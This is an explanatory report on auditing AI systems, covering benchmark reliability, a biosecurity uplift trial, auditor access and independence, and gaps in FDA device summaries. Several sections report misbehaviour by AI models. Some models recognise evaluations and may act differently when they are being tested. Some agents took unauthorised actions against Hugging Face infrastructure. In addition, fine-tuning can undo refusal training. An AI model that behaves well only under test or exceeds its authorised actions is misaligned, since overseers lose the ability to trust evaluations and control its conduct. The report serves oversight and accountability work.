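- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

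Many benchmarks also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues cite a maths exam for students without calculators, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on this exam wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. It is unclear how common such convenience samples are. In the paper's results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on them entirely and another 27.0% partly, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the total.

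The other percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies developed but did not publish at a conference, including many of the safety tests in companies' own reports.

### Knowledge tests and a laboratory trial

To test whether a general-purpose model could help someone misuse biology or chemistry, developers commonly give it questions to answer, because this is quick and cheap. A low score can be good evidence of safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert skill in solving laboratory problems. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because the questions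 are much easier than the real work.

Leading models stopped getting low scores on tests of chemical and biological knowledge some time ago. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) adds human results for six tests in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three, though the experts took a harder version of one test. Auditors can't tell from knowledge tests like these whether a leading model is safe or dangerous.

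A direct trial gives people the model and measures what they can do with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure with both beneficial and harmful uses.

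Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because very few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models made no difference.

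Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People in the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

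Novices gained much more from AI in tests on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

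The laboratory trial is unusually easy to audit. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and an independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers also disclose that they lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

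The trial doesn't show what later models can do. It ended in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and they expect novices to get better at using AI. An auditor could give a new model the same knowledge tests that the models in the trial took. The trial would still be relevant if the new model did no better, but someone would have to run a new trial if it did much better.

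### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, in which case the score doesn't predict its behaviour in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on test recognition. According to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests.

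Testers usually look for signs that a model suspects a test in its written reasoning, but that reasoning can mislead them. In tests by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the newer model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may only be less visible.

Anthropic concluded in 2025 that making tests more realistic should help, after evaluators found signs in about 13% of transcripts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized it was being tested (Fortune, 2025).

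### From behaviour to harm

A system can cause more harm than its score indicates, even if it behaves as it did in the test. Suppose doctors used to read every chest scan within an hour. With the program, they read flagged scans within ten minutes and the others within four hours. Of the 16 patients with a tension collapse, the six whose scans were flagged would be seen sooner. The other ten would wait up to four hours and might die because the hospital bought the program. The company could reduce this harm without improving the program by getting hospitals to keep the one-hour limit for unflagged scans.

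For a general-purpose model, the harm also depends on how many people try to misuse it. If each of 100 people independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the procedure into separate tasks, so the 5% in their trial doesn't estimate each person's chance of succeeding at misuse. The trial's averages also don't describe the people governments worry about most, who may be more skilled and determined than student volunteers.

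### What a second team needs

Another team can check a score only if it can run the same test. For a language model, the team needs more than the list of questions to do that.

| Record | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with its safeguards | The same model can refuse a request with one safeguard and answer it with another |
| Full prompts | Small changes in wording can change the answers |
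| Tools and limits on time and computing | A model with a calculator may pass a maths test that it would otherwise fail |
| Sampling settings | Models choose words partly at random, and these settings control how much |
| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time |
| Grader and its error rate | If the grader passes 5% of wrong answers, a model that is always wrong scores 5% |
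| Excluded runs | With 8 successes in 100 runs, leaving out 20 crashed runs raises the score from 8% to 10% |
| Per-item results | The same total can come from different successes and failures |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why the version matters. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested variants of one model with different safeguards. An early variant without the outer layer of filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A report that gave only the model's name could have described any of these results.

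A team that repeats an evaluation shouldn't expect to get the same score. If a model solves each of 100 tasks half the time, two runs will differ by ten points or more about 18% of the time. The original report therefore has to give the number of runs and how much their scores varied, or nobody can tell a failed repetition from chance.

If a language model did the grading, the second team needs the same details about it that an auditor needs about a model that labels data, including its version, its instructions and how often it agrees with experts.

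### What published reports leave out

Researchers published two checklists for evaluation reports in 2025. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who did it and who paid for it. STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) covers the method in much more detail, but only for question-based tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

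| | Audit cards | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Justifications, assumptions and limitations; who tested what, and how; access and resources; integrity; review | 28 criteria on the threat, the test and its grading, the model's set-up, its results, a human comparison and the conclusions |
| Reports compared with it | 20, from 2023 to 2025 | 3, from spring 2025 |
| Missing from all of them | Conditions under which the findings expire | Among others, an example question, a full account of how testers got the best out of the model, and the results that would have changed the conclusion |

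Staufer and colleagues gave each report 0 to 2 points for each entry on the card, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations and on what the evaluation covered, and lowest on integrity, which includes how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. Only 3 of the 20 reports included anything about this, and they mostly described the people hired for comparison with the model, not the evaluators. Hong and colleagues needed only a few sentences to disclose that two funders each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

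The lack of expiry conditions is a serious problem because developers often change their models. A report could include, for example, a condition that its findings no longer apply if the developer fine-tunes the model further or gives it new tools.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, and seven were not met even partly by any. Each company could have improved its report by copying what the others did. For example, on a test of virology knowledge, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

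On the same virology test, the answer format determined whether o3 appeared to improve on the older o1. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick out all the correct options. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's results and didn't know about the change in format would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

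Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and they examined only three reports, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, but basic omissions continue. In September 2026, two Stanford researchers, including one of the creators of audit cards, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card didn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal test for made-up answers. Without that number, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval.

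Both sets of researchers score only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a useless test.

### Results for each test item

The per-item results for the chest scans would be a table of 1,200 rows, each giving a scan's number, patient code, label, severity, raw score and alarm. An auditor could use this table to recount the 285, work out the sensitivity for tension collapses, and allow for patients who had two scans, none of which is possible from the 95% alone.

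Per-item results also show what an update changed. Suppose releases 2.1 and 2.2 each find 285 of the 300 collapses, but 2.2 finds ten small ones that 2.1 missed and misses ten large ones that 2.1 found. The update would have made the program more dangerous without changing its score.

Two language models with the same accuracy often get different questions right. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

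Few developers publish the data that would reveal this. None of the 16 sources in Singh's August 2026 audit had released per-item results for the tasks in question, though three had done so for other tasks. Five of the 16 reported too little for a reader to assess the claim. The sample is small and contains no medical or driving systems, so it doesn't show what data the developers of those systems keep. They may well give regulators files that they don't publish.

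### Whether publishing test items spoils them

Developers have good reason to keep test questions secret, because published questions end up in the training data of later models. But secrecy makes a test hard to judge. Reed and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude 4 report described a private test of 33 questions so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning.

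Publishing one typical question with its answer would solve much of this problem and sacrifice only one question. If the question is dangerous, the developer can black out the sensitive parts and still show how difficult it is. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent organisation, such as a government safety institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. The hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used can also keep the questions secret while proving that a test took place.

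Per-item results can spoil a test even if nobody publishes the questions. If each question has two possible answers, a developer who sees the mark for each one can work out the whole answer key. This is another reason for the holder of a secret test set to give the developer only totals while the set is in use. The auditor can have the per-item results immediately, and the holder can publish them when it retires the set. This reason for withholding the results doesn't apply if the questions are already public.

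Some tests are uncontaminated only until their answers are published. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The description gives the number and source of the results without revealing any answers. But the academics will presumably publish their results, and models trained after that may have seen them. The report on such a test should therefore include when the test expires.

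## What access auditors need and who controls it

An auditor could use the table of 1,200 results to check the chest-scan company's 95% figure, but the company holds the table. Unless a law or contract gives the auditor a right to see it, the company can refuse, and the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true. The company also controls access to the scans, the training lists, the test log and the model.

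### Which access tests which claim

An auditor rarely needs every kind of access. For example, the model's weights wouldn't help an auditor recount the 285 flagged scans. The table pairs each of six kinds of access with claims about the chest-scan program.

| Access | A claim it can test | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The four hospitals' counts add up to 1,200 | Whether the counts are true |
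| Queries to the system | Release 2.1 finds at least 90% of collapses in the auditor's own scans | How the company arrived at its 95% |
| The datasets | No patient is in both the training and the test data | Whether the company also trained on other data |
| Model internals | The weights on sale are the weights the company tested | Which versions the company tried and dropped |
| Development logs | The company fixed the alarm threshold before the test | What staff did on computers that keep no log |
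| Staff interviews | Staff knew about the portable scanners before the test | Whether the answers are true, without records to confirm them |

Interviews are weak evidence, according to the PCAOB's standard, but they help auditors decide what to examine. If an engineer mentions that "we redid the test after the second hospital's scans looked odd," the auditor has a reason to ask for the first test.

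Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of general-purpose models rely on public information and publicly available products, the first two rows of the table. They want auditors to have the access described in the other four rows too, along with records of how a company allocates computing power and makes safety decisions.

### Why queries alone are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries alone. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights, follow its internal calculations and fine-tune it. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documentation and internal test results.

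Part of their argument is about searching for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to know which small changes to a chest scan would make the program miss the collapse. A 256 × 256 scan has 65,536 pixels. With queries alone, the auditor could change one pixel at a time and watch the program's raw score, which takes about 65,000 queries per scan. With the weights, the auditor can use a standard calculation to find the effect of every pixel at once, using about as much computation as a few queries. Better search methods need fewer queries, but they still only estimate what the auditor could calculate directly from the weights.

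Queries also test the whole system, so the auditor can't tell which part made it safe. SecureBio could see that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, without its outer filters, rarely refused requests, but someone with access to only the public product would have seen refusals.

A model may also have abilities that it doesn't show when asked. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and a short round of fine-tuning can undo that training. An auditor who can only query the model sees the refusals, while one who is allowed to fine-tune it can find out what a thief could do with stolen weights.

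The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. With query access alone, an auditor can refute the claim that a model never gives harmful answers by finding one. Query access is also enough for the best test of the chest-scan program's sensitivity, which is to run it on new scans that the auditor has collected and labelled. Access to the weights matters more when someone claims that a failure is impossible or that a model lacks an ability. But methods for interpreting weights are immature, so even an auditor with access to the weights may not reach a firmer conclusion.

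The Volkswagen scandal is evidence both for and against the need for auditors to see inside a system. Software in the company's diesel cars cut emissions fully only when it detected the conditions of a laboratory test. Researchers in West Virginia noticed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the software. They could do this because anyone can hire a car and drive it anywhere. An auditor who tests a model on the developer's servers has less freedom, since the developer can see every query and who sent it.

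### Why developers limit access, and the usual compromises

Developers have good reasons for some limits on auditors' access. Hospitals supply scans on condition that few people see them, and a scan without a name can still identify a patient. Training methods are trade secrets, and test questions lose their value once they leak. The weights of a large model fit on a few disks, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards, so every additional person with access adds risk.

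One compromise is a reading room on the developer's premises, where auditors read documents or code on the developer's computers and leave without copies. Lawyers have long examined source code this way in patent disputes. But auditors usually can't use their own software, and the developer can see which files interest them.

A secure data environment suits patient data better. The scans stay on a server run by the hospital or a neutral organisation, the auditor analyses them there, and staff check every result before it leaves. These checks can remove the results the auditor most needs, because many such environments withhold any count below five or ten to avoid identifying someone. In the chest-scan test, a limit of five would hide both the four missed collapses on portable scanners and the four collapses in children. The auditor should agree in advance to report at least that a group was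 too small to support a claim.

If the auditor holds the test set, it is protected from the developer, but the developer then has to trust the auditor with the program. The sealed hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used can protect both the test set and the program. For white-box tests, Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer could run the auditor's analysis on the weights and return only the results, so nobody outside the company handles the model.

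Brundage and colleagues also propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, a practice common in other industries. Their alternative is to have an AI system summarise the material, but then the auditor can't check what the summary left out and would have to audit the summariser too.

### Four levels of assurance

Access varies so much that two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion with very different amounts of support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much the auditors took on trust. They designed the levels for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

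| Level | What the auditor can assess | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | The peak of current practice; recommended as the starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company states | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
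| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, including whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Not the company's honesty: the auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

For the chest-scan company, an AAL-1 auditor might recalculate the result from the company's own files and run the program on some new scans. An AAL-2 auditor might also compare the files with the hospitals' archives, read the development logs and find out how managers decide whether a release is safe enough. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to detect whether the company kept two sets of logs.

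Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for technical and organisational reasons. Proofs that a model came from particular training data are too slow for the largest models, and a hash can't reveal a second model that the company never mentioned. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to account for what all the company's computers did, including undeclared ones. There are also too few qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the number must grow quickly without a loss of quality. They call for research and trial audits to make the top two levels possible.

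The levels also depend on how long access lasts. A company may change its model or the surrounding software a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want occasional deep audits, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between. The monitoring requires a standing connection to the company's systems, which is harder to negotiate than a visit.

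Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if companies adopted its proposals. But the paper also recommends stricter rules for auditors.

### Legal rights to see and test

European law gives some auditors access whether or not the developer likes it. Annex VII of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out what a notified body may see and test:

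1. It examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection. The access extends only as far as the task requires.
3. It can demand further evidence or tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the model, including its parameters. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

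The notified body can also visit the premises where the developer designs and tests the system, and can run more tests during its periodic audits.

This order makes sense for a product like the chest-scan program because most of the ways its 95% figure could mislead, such as overlapping patients or wrong labels, show up in the data and not in the weights. It would suit a general-purpose model less well, for the reasons Casper and colleagues give.

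Few developers will go through the whole procedure. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only some biometric systems need a notified body, and developers assess the rest themselves. For AI in medical devices, the assessment follows medical device law. The powers over data, tests and models in points 2 to 4 will also apply to these devices when the delayed duties start in 2028.

These powers apply to the developer, and the annex gives a notified body no right to search a hospital's archive. The body could therefore examine all 1,200 scans and still not know whether the hospital had sent every scan from March. To find out, it would need the hospital's cooperation, which the developer can secure by putting audit rights into its contract with the hospital.

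Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law covers companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, so it wouldn't give anyone access to the chest-scan company.

### Voluntary access and the White House accord

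Until then, access to the leading models in the United States depends mostly on agreements. NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre, CAISI, has agreements to evaluate models before release and has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers can decline such requests. In September 2026 Anthropic didn't submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

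President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The text, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", asks for "robust internal controls", as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

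- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

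The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

In the third layer, an auditor can confirm that a control operates as intended without showing that it is good enough. A filter might run on every request, as designed, and still let through half of the dangerous ones. 林 (2026) points out in *川普與科技業簽AI安全自律協議，稽核責任如何落實？* that the accord also sets no pass mark or audit frequency and doesn't require approval before release. The accord doesn't settle who chooses the auditor, whether anyone outside the company sees the report, how soon the company must fix a problem, or what happens if it doesn't.

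In December the White House published the first deadlines, none of which applies to the audits themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold the first board committee review by then.

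The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before the standards exist. That isn't necessarily a problem, since auditors need time to prepare. But an audit compares evidence with criteria, and each company will write its own criteria. An auditor who finds those criteria too weak should be free to say so in the report.

### Who pays the auditor

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic pays Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that this isn't how it should work. An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

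The company's freedom to choose its auditor is as much of a problem as its paying for the audit. Suppose five honest audit firms each have a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw, independently of the others. If the company hires them one after another until one gives it a clean report, and publishes only that report, it has a 67% chance of getting a clean report from one of the five.

Other industries have the same conflict and limit it. EU manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, but national authorities designate these bodies and can withdraw the designation. Large American companies pay their financial auditors, but since 2002 a board committee, rather than the managers whose accounts they check, has had to hire them, and the PCAOB inspects the audit firms. The board committees in the White House accord could also hire auditors, though the accord doesn't assign them that task.

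Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait for a period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Who may edit or delay the report

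Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators independence in September 2026. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to have access similar to employees' and to publish key findings "without editorial control", while OpenAI promised "editorial independence". That month, a letter backed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such embedded evaluation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

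In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. As of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over publication, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

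Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It told Reuters that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose when the cuts were large.

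The Reuters account relies on anonymous sources and describes unfinished talks, but Anthropic's own reply confirms that it can block some reports. That gives it much more power than OpenAI has under its stated practice, because readers can see a marked gap in a report but can't tell that a company rejected a report they never heard of. Anthropic's reason would justify letting it correct a new firm's factual errors, but a right to comment would be enough for that.

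Redacting trade secrets can also remove findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a company might regard a model's training tasks as a trade secret, but if they closely resemble the safety tests, readers need to know that to interpret the model's score.

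METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated how OpenAI's agents had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face's infrastructure. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and had access to more than 1,000 logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. They praised the access and stated that, apart from exclusions marked in the report, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions.

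This is fairly good practice, because readers know who could change the text and where the gaps are. Changes in emphasis and tone are harder to judge. The same facts can be presented as a serious failure or a minor lapse, and only someone with both drafts could tell whether the comments had softened the report. An auditor could deal with this by giving the earlier draft to a regulator or the independent board committee.

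A company can also weaken a report by delaying it. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a report it holds back for four months will describe a model that customers no longer use. A contract can prevent this by giving the company a fixed period, such as two weeks, to point out errors and secrets, after which the auditor may publish.

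### Who accredits auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls and checks only a few of them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if auditors had to be accredited. But the gap is real, and 林's account of the text agrees with hers.

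Accreditation has to cover two kinds of skill. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine controls and records. Neither skill, Desai adds, qualifies someone to assess everything. The accreditor also needs agreed methods to test applicants on. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

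Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. No such body oversees the audits that the six companies have promised.

Critics also disagree about whom auditors should be independent of. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophes from AI. Government evaluators can face similar concerns. Officials at the US government's AI evaluation centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Even evaluators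 who aren't paid by a company may feel pressure if their superiors want to promote the industry. Disclosing such ties lets readers compare audits by people with different interests, though it doesn't remove the ties.

### When access does not become evidence

Even an independent auditor with every kind of access may learn very little. In September 2026, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published an argument that access alone does not provide evidence. An auditor still has to select records, test them and show that they support the conclusion.

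How logs are selected can determine what an auditor can conclude from them, even with the same access and the same number of pages read. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 logs of an AI agent's work and finds no unauthorised action. If the auditor drew them at random from 100,000 logs, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all the logs, or about 300, contain one. If the company picked the 1,000, the auditor can draw no conclusion about the other 99,000.

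Auditors may also fail to use the access they have. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the firm announced every visit in advance and never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. The purchase records might have revealed the fraud. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or check such records unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. EU law now requires them to inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every five years.

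An audit report should therefore list what the auditor asked for, what the company refused, what the auditor examined and who selected it. For the chest-scan program, it might read: "We saw all 1,200 scans and the training list. We confirm that release 2.1 flagged 285 of 300 positive scans. The company refused access to the log of earlier tests, so we cannot say how many other versions it tried on the scans."

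## What the evidence shows about medical devices and automated vehicles

An outsider checking a real product usually has less information than the auditor of the invented chest-scan program. The main public record for medical devices in the United States is the summary that accompanies each FDA decision, and for automated cars it is a list of crashes that companies have to report.

### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

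*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries of all 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Of these devices, 668 went through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but doesn't always require new clinical evidence. The table shows how many summaries lacked information that an auditor would need.

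| Missing information | Summaries without it | What an auditor can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 323 (46.7%) | How the manufacturer chose and compared cases |
| Sample size | 368 (53.3%) | Whether luck could explain the score |
| Number of test sites | 564 (81.6%) | Whether the result depends on one hospital |
| Patients' demographics | 660 (95.5%) | Whether the test covered the buyer's patients |
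| Sensitivity | 525 (76.0%) | How many cases the device misses |

Some gaps are harmless. Software that sharpens a scanner's images, for example, has no sensitivity to report.

The paper's abstract gives the number of summaries without a sample size as 385, but the percentage next to it, 53.3%, fits the 368 in the results. The results also give the same count, 323, for summaries that lacked a study design and for summaries that gave a sample size. This may be a coincidence, and readers can check it because the researchers put their dataset online.

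Half of the summaries that gave a sample size reported 300 patients or fewer. If a quarter of 300 patients have the condition, as in the chest-scan test, the measured sensitivity depends on only 75 cases. A device that found 71 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 95%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

All these devices received clearance more than three years ago. The FDA called for more transparency in 2021, so Lin and colleagues compared devices from before that year with later ones.

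| | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 or later (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Test data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Assessment of bias between groups | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Study described as retrospective or prospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Peer-reviewed paper about the device | 43.7% | 31.9% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |

The newer devices may have fewer papers partly because research takes time to publish. That delay can't explain the drop in safety assessments, which belong in a summary written at the time of clearance. The paper also reports that clinical outcomes became more common, rising from 5 devices to 28. The total of 33 is hard to reconcile with its other results, which include only three summaries with patient outcomes and five with measures of efficiency.

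A second survey, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), examined 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and didn't mention one either way for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 145 had separate information on men and women, and 117 had separate information on different age groups.

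Manufacturers later recalled 43 of the 903 devices. Of the recalled devices, 30% had reported a clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. This doesn't show that clinical studies prevent recalls, because two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, and hardware can fail in ways a study of accuracy wouldn't reveal. The recalls Lin and colleagues list include one for a weak battery and one for a probe handle that might crack.

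Reports of harm are also poor evidence. In the FDA's database of device problems, Lin and colleagues found 489 reports, including 30 of injuries and one of a death, all concerning 36 of the 691 devices. The other 655 may work well, but hospitals and manufacturers are known to underreport problems. If a program misses a collapsed lung, the hospital will probably record a late diagnosis rather than a faulty device.

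### Trials and patient outcomes

Accuracy figures, even complete ones, wouldn't show whether patients do better. That takes a study of what happens to patients.

Few AI medical devices have been tested in registered trials. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a trial. Of these, twelve had posted results, twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the authorised devices, they found only three trials.

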